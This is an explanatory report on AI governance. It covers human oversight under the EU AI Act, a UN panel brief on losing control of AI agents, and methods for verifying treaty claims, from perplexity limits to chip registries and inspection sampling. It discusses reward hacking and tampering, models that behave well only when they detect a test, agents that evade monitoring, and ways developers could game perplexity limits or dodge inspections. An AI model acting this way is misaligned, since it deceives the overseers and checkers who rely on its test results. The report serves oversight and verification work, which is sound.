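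This covers authorisation, detection, stopping and reversal, but sets no target for any of them and does not say how quickly anyone must be able to intervene. Its only numerical requirement applies to systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. Two reviewers who approved every match would meet this requirement without catching any errors.

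Article 14 would also have done little about the agents that prompted the Panel's September brief, because the Act does not list cybersecurity testing as a high-risk use and generally exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market.

The law assumes, on poor evidence, that a competent person with the right information will catch mistakes. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded in 2022 that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. He argued that such policies can do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifting the blame to the people who operate them.

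In a 2023 experiment published in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms after seeing ratings from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made some of those ratings wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the supposed AI was right, but 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating only 20% of the time when it was wrong. Under the Act, overseers should remain aware of this tendency to trust machines too much, which psychologists call automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since experienced radiologists presumably know that software makes mistakes.

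In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments and found that a person working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better at the task than the AI, and to worsen them when the AI was better. This is a problem for relying on human reviewers to control frontier AI, because the reviewers will be least useful on the tasks where the systems are strongest. Most of these experiments asked people to accept or reject a single piece of advice, and following an agent through hundreds of steps may be harder still.

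Regulators could at least measure how well reviewers catch errors. Airport security services add fake images of weapons to scans of real luggage and count how many the screeners notice. An organisation could likewise insert known errors into the decisions its reviewers see. A reviewer who approves everything would score zero within a day, even with complete training records.

### The Panel's brief on losing control

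In its September 2026 brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI applied the idea of control to the Hugging Face break-in, in which no person directed the agents' individual steps. The Panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. This would normally mean that people can do none of the three, and on that reading the summer's events were not a loss of control, because people did stop the agents. The brief is consistent with this reading, since it presents the incident as a warning of one possible route to loss of control. Others use the term more loosely. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), for example, applies it to the events themselves. A treaty that required states to report "loss of control" would have to specify which meaning it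 uses, because the looser one covers several incidents from 2026 and the stricter one may cover none.

"Reliably" should also be defined as a success rate, and the rate required may depend on what the agent can do. An operator who can stop an agent in 99 attempts out of 100 has reliable control of a customer service bot, but perhaps not of an agent with access to a power grid.

Bengio's three conditions for loss of control are a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and a permissive environment. Training can produce a misaligned goal through reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not want, or reward tampering, in which it interferes with the scoring process. The environment includes the access people give an agent and the barriers they put around it. The conditions are not independent, because a more capable agent is also better at finding gaps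 in its environment and hiding what it does. The five quantities above mostly measure the environment. They would provide little information about an agent's goals, and good figures for today's agents might not hold for more capable ones.

The Panel declined to estimate the likelihood of severe loss of control and did not estimate when it might happen. It warned that stopping the agents this time does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones. The House of Lords Library reports that experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk. Nobody knows how quickly AI will acquire the capabilities that undermine control, or whether systems would use them. The consequences of losing control would also depend on what the system had power over.

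The brief's options come from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. One option is incident reporting. The Panel points out that an AI failure at one company could spread to others, including abroad, and that each organisation or country sees too few of the incidents to spot every new pattern. Aviation had a similar problem, and since 1976 American pilots have been able to report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them. AI developers have no equally neutral body to report to, and a company that expects a lawsuit will be slower to report its mistakes than a pilot who has been promised leniency.

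Another option is independent scrutiny, and a third is to use several layers of safeguards, which nuclear engineers call defence in depth. Two safeguards that each miss one harmful action in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their failures are unrelated. But an agent that understands how both safeguards work may get past them for the same reason, and then the second adds little. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) raises this worry, asking whether today's safeguards will still work once agents can plan around them. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports a warning from Panel member Qinghua Lu that the older industries' practices "may not be enough" as agents become more capable and harder to monitor. She wants assurance that covers both the AI and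 the system around it.

The press release goes further, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". The incident is weak evidence for this because, by the Panel's own account, basic cybersecurity practices were missing, so it shows little about how well they would have worked. The claim may be right about future agents, but it needs evidence from a case in which the developer took ordinary precautions and they failed.

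### "Rogue" agents and responsible people

Some critics think the vocabulary of control misplaces the blame. In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026), Glyn Moody calls the word "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good headlines but obscures many important issues. Tucker and colleagues say the system in the OpenAI case "did exactly what it was built to do". They argue that harmful shortcuts were the logical result of developers giving agents a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways to reach it and enforcing few rules. They also object to treating an agent's written reasoning as a record of its motives, because that reasoning is only text that is plausible given the training data and the context.

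The Panel anticipated part of this. In a note in the brief, it explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply humanlike minds, and that the behaviour follows from "deliberate corporate choices" about training, testing and deployment. Tucker and colleagues reply that the Panel then departs from its own note, for example when it writes that agents "willingly" risked getting no reward for the benefit of the group. They have a point, because "willingly" describes a state of mind rather than observable behaviour.

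Describing what a machine did need not excuse the people who built it. An accident investigator who reports that a car's brakes failed has not cleared the manufacturer, and usually gives the court its best evidence. Saying "It did exactly what it was built to do" is also misleading if it suggests that OpenAI wanted the result. The company's choices made the behaviour possible, but no one there intended it. People need to know both facts, the first to assign responsibility and the second to prevent a repeat. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity community and AI safety researchers, who largely saw the incidents as a crisis of alignment.

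Tucker and colleagues would rely more on corporate liability. The Panel mentions liability as an established way to make those responsible bear the costs of unsafe activity, but considers it difficult to prove causation, define reasonable care and cover losses too large for one firm. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, also finds that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

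Measures of oversight would narrow one of these gaps. A court can more easily decide whether a developer took reasonable care if it knows that the developer let an agent act once a second, took ten minutes to stop it and had never tested the stop procedure than if the only question is whether the agent went "rogue". Each of those facts results from a decision somebody at the company made, and none depends on what, if anything, the agent intended.

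## What makes a claim about AI verifiable

If states agree on limits for AI, each will want to know whether companies in the other states are keeping to them, and those companies will hold nearly all the evidence. A court that wants to know how long a developer took to stop an AI agent can order the company to hand over its records, but a foreign government usually cannot.

Verification means checking a specific claim with evidence that does not depend on trusting the party that made the claim. "Our AI is safe" is too vague to check. "No training run at this data centre used more than 10^25 operations in 2027" is much more specific, although the parties would still have to agree whether two runs that build on each other count as one.

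### The parts of a verification problem

Verification needs a precise claim, evidence such as records of what the chips did, and a checker such as an agency that both sides accept. Unlike a factory testing its own light bulbs for accidental faults, the checker is dealing with a party that has a reason to cheat, and has to consider what the evidence would look like if that party had spent a year preparing to deceive them.

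The last part is a limit on what the checker may reveal. A developer will not want rivals to learn how it trains its models, and governments may not want that knowledge to spread either. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR could check Anthropic's claims, but readers of the report mostly have to trust METR. That may be good enough for the American public. The Chinese government would probably want a checker it had helped to choose, or a method that convinces both sides without revealing much to either.

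People often use "verification" loosely for several related activities, which differ in whom an outsider has to trust.

| Activity | Example | Whom an outsider has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | A tester measures how often an agent obeys an order to stop | The tester |
| Monitoring | A company logs everything the agent does at work | Whoever keeps the logs |
| Auditing | An auditor compares a developer's records with a standard | Whoever wrote the records |
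| Transparency | A developer publishes its own figures | The developer |
| Verification | A checker tests a claim with evidence the developer could not easily fake | The checker and the method |

A test result, log or published figure can serve as evidence in verification if the checker can tell whether anyone has tampered with it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives the company's own figures on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides up its compute. Publishing these figures provides transparency. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators to monitor such figures, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This monitoring will become verification if the evaluators can collect the underlying data themselves.

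### Four claims, from easy to hard

A chip's location is among the easier things to verify. The chip is either in the declared building or not, an inspector can repeat the check later, and the result reveals almost nothing about what the chip is computing.

The size of a training run is harder to verify because it is a total over thousands of chips and several months. A developer can split a run between two sites or record part of it as other work. Outside estimates can also be badly wrong. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, far fewer than outsiders had assumed.

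Checking that a developer ran a particular safety test is harder still. The checker has to establish that the developer tested the same model it sells, that it did not run the test 20 times and report only the best result, and that the answers were not in the model's training data. Even then, the checker has verified only that the test took place, and scientists still have to judge whether it measures anything important.

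The hardest claim to verify is that a system will stay under human control, because the claim covers situations that have not happened yet. No number of successful tests can prove it, though a single failure would refute it. The model may also behave well only when it detects a test, which would mislead the checker even if no one at the company intended it. Checkers will therefore have to settle for narrower claims, such as that staff stopped the system within ten minutes in each of 100 surprise drills.

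### Why one alarm proves little

Suppose an agency screens 1,000 data centres for illegal training runs, and 20 of them are conducting such runs. The check catches 95% of violators but also wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites. It would therefore flag 19 violators and 49 compliant sites, so only about 28% of the 68 flagged sites would be violators. A government that publicly accused all 68 would be wrong about 49 of them, and some of the accusations would be against other states.

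The screening is still useful, because it cuts the number of suspects from 1,000 to 68 and leaves only one violator among the 932 sites it clears. But the agency needs a follow-up inspection before it accuses anyone. If a second check has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to those of the first, about 18 violators and two or three compliant sites will fail both, and about 88% of the remaining suspects will be violators. To keep the errors unrelated, the second check has to use a different kind of evidence. If both checks rely on electricity use, a site that runs large weather simulations may fail twice for the same innocent reason.

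Violators can also learn how the check works and adapt. If it then catches only half of them, 10 will escape, and the share of violators among the flagged sites will fall to 17%.

In August 1997, seismometers recorded a small tremor near Russia's Arctic nuclear test site, and American officials suspected a secret explosion. Seismologists located the tremor under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and concluded that it was probably an earthquake.

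### Perplexity as a limit on capability

Even a reliable check is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. AI companies argued about a case of this in late 2026, after Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a common yardstick for comparing developers' models and informing shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and his yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen in training. The model reads the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives a probability, p, to the token that actually comes next. Over N tokens:

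log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (sum of ln p)

A lower figure means better prediction. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). If OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is usual, the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens was about 37%. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70, where that mean would be about 50%.

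He thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, so measuring perplexity could give warning of them before anyone knows which abilities to test for. He wants developers to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and to stay within them until people can understand and monitor AI better. Eight days later, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader case for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want developers to have safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

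Anyone with the model and the test text can verify a perplexity figure by recalculating it, but outsiders cannot repeat OpenAI's measurement because it used the company's internal source code as the test text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set, though they note that Pachocki does not name anyone to judge compliance.

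Comparing companies' scores also takes care, because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a sum of −ln p of 900 for both. If one company's software splits the passage into 1,000 tokens, its model scores 0.90. If the other's splits it into 1,300, its model scores 0.69 and seems to have reached the level that Pachocki is worried about. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a limit on the per-token score would stop Anthropic first. Measuring per character instead would largely fix this, and OpenAI staff quickly replied that adjusting the figures was not hard.

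Deliberate cheating is a more serious problem. Larsen and his co-authors imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives some correct tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. An auditor would notice that, but a developer could instead scale every probability down to 90% of its value and spread the remaining 10% evenly over all possible tokens. The log-perplexity would rise by about 0.1, which could take a model from 0.69 to a safe-looking 0.79 without changing its first choice of token. Auditors could check the training code and data for such tricks, and train the model a little further to recover hidden abilities. They would have more trouble with a change that might have an honest purpose, such as a new training objective.

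Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls the measure "an excellent research tool" but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that developers can game it, at almost no cost, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). Another is that it covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and developers' software rewards success. Kaplan compared OpenAI's perplexity figures with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks:

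| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) finds little difference between OpenAI's figures for GPT-4 and those for GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, although pretraining has improved quickly since then.

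Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to give models unintended goals. He says there is evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves that if a compact model of the usual design predicts some sequence accurately and confidently, there must be another sequence that it gets wrong despite very low perplexity. This is a reason not to use perplexity to choose between two similar models, but it has little bearing on large changes over a broad set of texts.

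Kaplan would also track a model's capabilities after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are closer to what people worry about but harder to check. Even with unusual access, METR found that much of the evidence about the speed-up at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations.

Larsen and his co-authors support a perplexity limit as one measure among several, even though developers could keep discovering better training methods during a pause and catch up quickly afterwards. Using the limit alongside other measures seems right, because a model that crosses it probably deserves a closer look, but one that stays below it may still be dangerous.

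### Assessors and inspectors

The UN's scientific panel could not enforce a limit of this kind, because the General Assembly restricted it to reviewing existing research and gave it no right to enter a data centre, demand records or test a model. It is an assessor, like the IPCC, whereas an inspector such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) collects its own evidence about whether particular parties are keeping their promises. IAEA inspectors visit nuclear sites, measure the material there, seal containers and install cameras. If a state breaks its agreement, the agency's board can report it to the UN Security Council.

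Ho and colleagues also kept the two jobs in separate institutions. They compared their proposed governance organisation to the IAEA, and thought the new organisation might audit developers and issue certificates or licences. They expected monitoring across major geopolitical divides to be very difficult.

It makes sense to keep assessment and inspection separate, because an assessor should publish its evidence so that other scientists can criticise it, while an inspector has to keep some secrets and be prepared to accuse a government of lying. If the Panel also did inspections, states that feared such accusations would fight much harder over who sat on it.

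Inspectors can do their work correctly and still miss a violation. Until 1991 the IAEA regularly checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared, while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly at a site the agency was inspecting. The agency later sought wider access, which states can grant under an additional protocol adopted in 1997. An AI inspectorate that visited only registered data centres would have the same weakness.

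The Panel could help future inspectors by reviewing what researchers know about each method's error rates. For most methods, though, someone would first have to measure those rates.

### The Group of Scientific Experts

Seismologists did this kind of work for nuclear tests. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts, with members from both sides of the Cold War, to design an international system for detecting underground explosions. Governments told the group not to judge whether the system would be adequate for a treaty, a restriction that resembles the Panel's duty to be non-prescriptive.

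An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, but the two can be told apart. An event many kilometres down is almost certainly an earthquake, because nobody can drill a test shaft that deep. Explosions also tend to produce weaker waves along the Earth's surface than earthquakes that send equally strong waves through its interior.

In 1978 the group proposed a network of about 50 stations, and then tested its ideas at full scale. In 1984 stations in 37 countries exchanged summary measurements over the weather services' communications network. The group decided summaries were not enough, so in 1991 stations sent recordings of ground motion to four experimental data centres. The centres had trouble reconciling their results, and the group used a single centre near Washington for the third test, which began in 1995.

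By then governments were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which they adopted in 1996, and they used much of the group's design. The treaty provides for 50 primary seismic stations and 120 auxiliary ones, plus other sensors for sound waves and radioactive material. It also lets a state request an on-site inspection, which needs the votes of 30 of the 51 members of the treaty organisation's executive council. No state can use that procedure yet, because the treaty is not in force: several states that must ratify it have not. But the network operates, and it detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017.

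The end of the Cold War did much more to bring about the treaty than the seismologists did. But by the time governments were ready to negotiate, rival states had already tested a design together and found its worst faults.

AI researchers could copy this way of working. Experts from the United States, China and other countries could try one method for measuring training runs at a few data centres, let some operators cheat, and publish how many were not caught. The international network of government AI safety institutes has run joint tests since 2024, but these mainly test models rather than ways to catch a dishonest developer.

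The parallel with seismology is weaker in other respects. An explosion sends out seismic waves that a state can muffle but not stop, and neighbouring countries can record them from their own territory. A training run produces no comparable signal abroad, so checkers need much more help from the country they are checking. The physics of rock also stayed the same for the 20 years the seismologists needed, while AI developers may change their methods within months. Everyone also agreed on what an explosion was. A method for counting chips could develop along similar lines, but no comparable instrument exists yet for measuring human control.

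### Verifiable red lines

Some scientists want governments to ban certain AI capabilities or behaviour, and call these limits red lines. Participants in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western researchers, proposed several in Beijing in March 2024. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

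At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, participants including Geoffrey Hinton, Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio called for specific, verifiable red lines on how AI systems behave. They wanted these to take into account both what a system can do and how likely it is to do it. They also called for an international body in which national AI safety authorities would agree on tests and on how developers should demonstrate compliance. Two months later, Maria Ressa announced a wider appeal at the UN, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026. The closest candidate for such an agreement may be the Manchester Compact, which is planned for 2027. Ressa and Bengio both backed the appeal, but the Panel they now chair cannot recommend red lines, though it can assess whether anyone could verify them.

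The line on self-improvement would be hard to verify as written. Anthropic writes that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems. It is unclear whether a manager who approves such a project has approved each improvement the AI makes. Governments could instead require a named person to sign off on every training run above a certain size. Inspectors could check the signatures, but the person might sign everything without reading it.

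It is easier to establish what a system can do than what it is inclined to do. One successful demonstration proves that a model can copy itself to another computer, although a failed attempt may only mean that the testers were not skilful enough. To measure inclination, testers need many trials in which the model does not detect that it is being tested. The limits proposed in the Shanghai statement are therefore more meaningful than a cap on compute but much harder to verify.

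A treaty could use both measurements, such as compute or perplexity, and inspections of how a model behaves. Governments could set a threshold for compute or perplexity that most dangerous models would cross, and treat a crossing as grounds for an inspection. Many harmless models would cross it too, so the treaty should not make crossing it a violation.

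## Verifying chips, data centres and training runs

A treaty that uses a compute threshold to trigger inspections needs someone to measure the compute. Outsiders can check this more easily than most other things about AI because chips are physical objects that need buildings and electricity and come from very few factories, whereas anyone can copy data and algorithms in secret.

### Why compute can be counted

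Suppose a treaty covers training runs of more than 10^26 operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do at most about 10^15 operations a second, but the chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the run takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

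A developer could use 29,000 chips for 100 days or 2,900 chips for nearly three years. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the power draw of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts, so the larger cluster would draw about 29 megawatts day and night, roughly as much as 24,000 American homes.

Few companies can make these chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, according to *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, a separate body from the Panel. Only three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest circuits. A government that wants to track new chips can therefore start with a handful of factories.

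The idea of building a verification system on these facts goes back to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a Google DeepMind language model. Shavit's design has three parts: a record of who owns each chip, logs that the chips keep of their own activity, and training records that inspectors can compare with the logs. Later proposals have added other devices and ways to gather information from data centre staff.

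### Where the chips are

A chip registry lists each chip's serial number, owner and site. The manufacturer registers the chip, and each owner reports selling or moving it. Inspectors visit the site and check the chips' serial numbers, which manufacturers often burn into the chip, against the registry. A match proves that the owner still has the chip at the reported site. Inspectors learn how much computing power the owner has and where, but nothing about the models trained or run on it. The registry can be incomplete because companies sold millions of chips before any registry existed, and smugglers do not report their sales.

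Registries and inspections need no new technology. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) argues that governments could introduce checks on where exported chips are, who uses them and for what in about a year. The US export-control agency, the exporters or accredited auditors could carry out these checks.

A location check can run automatically between visits. TechSpot's *US politicians want to track Nvidia chips smuggled to China* explains that a server exchanges messages with the chip over a secure channel and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and the signal must travel both ways, so if a reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 500 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer. If a chip registered in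 Singapore replies to a server there within 5 milliseconds, it cannot be in China, though it could be in Malaysia.

The check shows roughly where a chip is and that it is switched on. It fails if someone copies the chip's secret identification key to another machine near the server. A chip that does not reply may be in a smuggler's data centre or may be unplugged.

The United States may soon require location checks on AI chips. The Chip Security Act, which eight members of Congress introduced in May 2025, would make chip companies build location-checking technology into their products before exporting them, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's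 representatives privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says working prototypes already run on H100 chips.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips. Periodic on-site audits would count as one, so the department might never require location checks. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that "periodic" does not mean random, and that an owner who can predict an audit can move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. The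 department could fix this by choosing the dates at random.

On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported that the House could vote on the bill that week.

### What the chips are running

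A chip in a declared building may still be doing forbidden work, and attestation gives an inspector some evidence of whether it is. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts up, it computes a hash of its control software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the hash with the key. The inspector can then confirm that a genuine chip was running approved software. The signature reveals little beyond the software version.

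Leading chips already have attestation features, but these work better against a careless company than against a determined government. Shavit notes that security experts generally expect that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its attestation. He would therefore combine attestation with inspections, since most physical attacks leave damage that is very hard to hide.

The newest chips also offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run code they have both reviewed without showing each other their data. For example, a developer could supply a model and an inspector could supply a secret test, and both would learn only the result. The UN Scientific Advisory Board thinks this already makes some verification possible, but doubts that it would keep every government from breaking in.

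Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would enforce rules as well as report on compliance. ARIA, a British government agency that funds high-risk research, commissioned three reports on the idea. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) gives an overview. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes components including a guarantee processor, which checks a chip's work against agreed rules, and a secure enclosure, which protects the hardware from tampering. The guarantees are called flexible because the parties could change the rules later. Such a device could confirm that a training run had stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data, or stop a run that exceeded the limit.

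Because the rules on FlexHEGs can be changed, whoever controls the updates might be able to shut down another country's data centres. A hidden flaw in the design would affect every chip that used it. FlexHEGs are still some way from wide use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, think the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to the chip.

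Inspectors who do not trust the chips can monitor the network cables instead. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange results constantly, so the traffic between them contains a detailed record of the job. A network tap intercepts this traffic, and inspectors later check whether the declared job would have produced it. Owners could add taps to chips they already have. Baker and colleagues would place the taps between the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a "Secure Gateway Device" on the link between a data centre and the outside world. Inspectors would then have fewer cables to guard, but they would have to infer what happened inside the data centre from the data entering and leaving it.

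A network tap should release only hashes or a verdict, because the raw traffic could reveal the model. The tap fails if the owner runs an extra cable around it or disguises forbidden work as permitted work.

Power meters inside the data centre are a cruder check. If the declared jobs account for only 60% of the electricity the chips used, the owner has to explain the rest. Meters reveal very little about the model, but for the same reason they cannot show what the other 40% was for.

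### Checking the training record

Shavit's method identifies a training run from the model's weights. The chip's control software briefly halts the chip at random moments and records a hash of the weights in its memory. If the moments were predictable, the owner could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The developer also keeps a transcript of the run, with the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. When inspectors find a hash on a chip, the developer must produce a transcript that leads to those weights. Shavit thinks inventing one would be very hard, because the fictitious training would have to end in exactly the right numbers, but nobody has proved it impossible.

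Rerunning the whole transcript would take as much computation as the original training. Inspectors can instead rerun random segments, starting each from one saved copy of the model and checking whether they reach the next. Suppose a run has 1,000 segments and the developer has falsified 50. Inspectors who rerun 20 segments have a 36% chance of missing all the false ones, and those who rerun 60 have about a 5% chance. For the run of 10^26 operations, rerunning 60 segments, or 6% of the total, would take about 174,000 chip-days, or 5,800 chips for a month, so the inspectors would need a large data centre of their own.

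The same code can also give slightly different results each time it runs. Inspectors therefore have to allow a margin of difference that is wide enough for honest developers to pass but too narrow to hide cheating. Baker and colleagues list another unsolved problem, which is how to detect code and data designed to fool a partial rerun.

Recomputation also requires access to the developer's most valuable files. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) proposes a neutral data centre that rival states would build and guard together. The developer would send its files there in encrypted form, inspectors would run secret tests on them, and only the verdict would leave the building. The hashes from the original run would show whether the developer had sent the real files. Both sides would have to trust the building and everything in it, and nobody has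 yet built a data centre that could protect such sensitive data from governments.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could in principle remove the need for a neutral building. A developer could prove that running approved code on data with a particular hash had produced a model with a particular hash, and a rival government could check the proof itself. But these proofs take a lot of computing to produce, and Shavit judged in 2023 that such cryptographic methods were too inefficient for cutting-edge training. If a proof took 1,000 times as much computing as the training itself, the developer in the example would need the same 29,000 chips for more than 270 years. A proof about one run would also not show that the developer had done no others.

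### How many chips to inspect

A large training run uses so many chips that a small random sample will probably include one of them. Suppose a country declares a million chips and secretly uses 29,000 of them for a forbidden run. Each random check then has a 2.9% chance of finding one of the 29,000, if inspectors can recognise it from its log. The chance that 100 checks all miss is:

(1 − 0.029)^100 ≈ 0.05

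The inspectors therefore miss the run about 5% of the time, although they check only one chip in 10,000. Smaller runs are much harder to catch. The table assumes that every run lasts 100 days.

| Size of the run (operations) | Chips used | Chance that 100 checks miss it | Checks needed to catch it 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 5% | about 100 |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 75% | about 1,000 |
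| 10^24 | 290 | 97% | about 10,000 |

Shavit's own formula allows for chips that took part in the run but recorded nothing. If each chip records its weights once every ten days on average and inspectors look at the past 30 days, about 95% of the chips involved will have a record. Accounting for the rest raises the chance of missing the run in the example from 5% to 6%. A record from before the run crossed the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped training at that point. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs of at least twice the limit, and a treaty would have to account for this when setting its limit.

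Several companies or countries could also each contribute a few chips to one run. Inspectors would then have to sample the whole world's chips as a single pool. Shavit estimated that catching a run of 10^25 operations this way, with 90% probability and within 30 days of its end, would take about 232,000 checks a year among ten million chips. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires 232 inspectors; the IAEA had 280 in 2021. Koopmanschap and Barten put the current number of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million, which would double the number of inspectors needed if those chips were as fast as the ones Shavit assumed. Inspections would still cost little compared with the chips.

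More seriously, the calculation covers only chips that inspectors can monitor. Scientists also use AI chips for work such as climate modelling. Shavit had no reliable way to tell such work from training, so he expected some chips to be exempt at first. If half the chips in the forbidden run are exempt or undeclared, inspectors who make 100 checks miss it 23% of the time. If all of them are undeclared, inspectors miss it every time, even if they check every declared chip.

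### Finding undeclared chips

Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the companies, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for, enough for 34 clusters of 29,000 chips each. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't show where it is, and Epoch has located the data centres that house only about 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large ones.

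Satellites can find large data centres by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, and its rows of cooling towers look out of place beside a building of only 2,000 square metres. Smaller sites are harder to spot, since one with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. In one study that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, an automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. This is weak evidence for a precise detection limit, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Satellite monitoring doesn't require permission from the country being observed, but the images don't show what the chips are computing.

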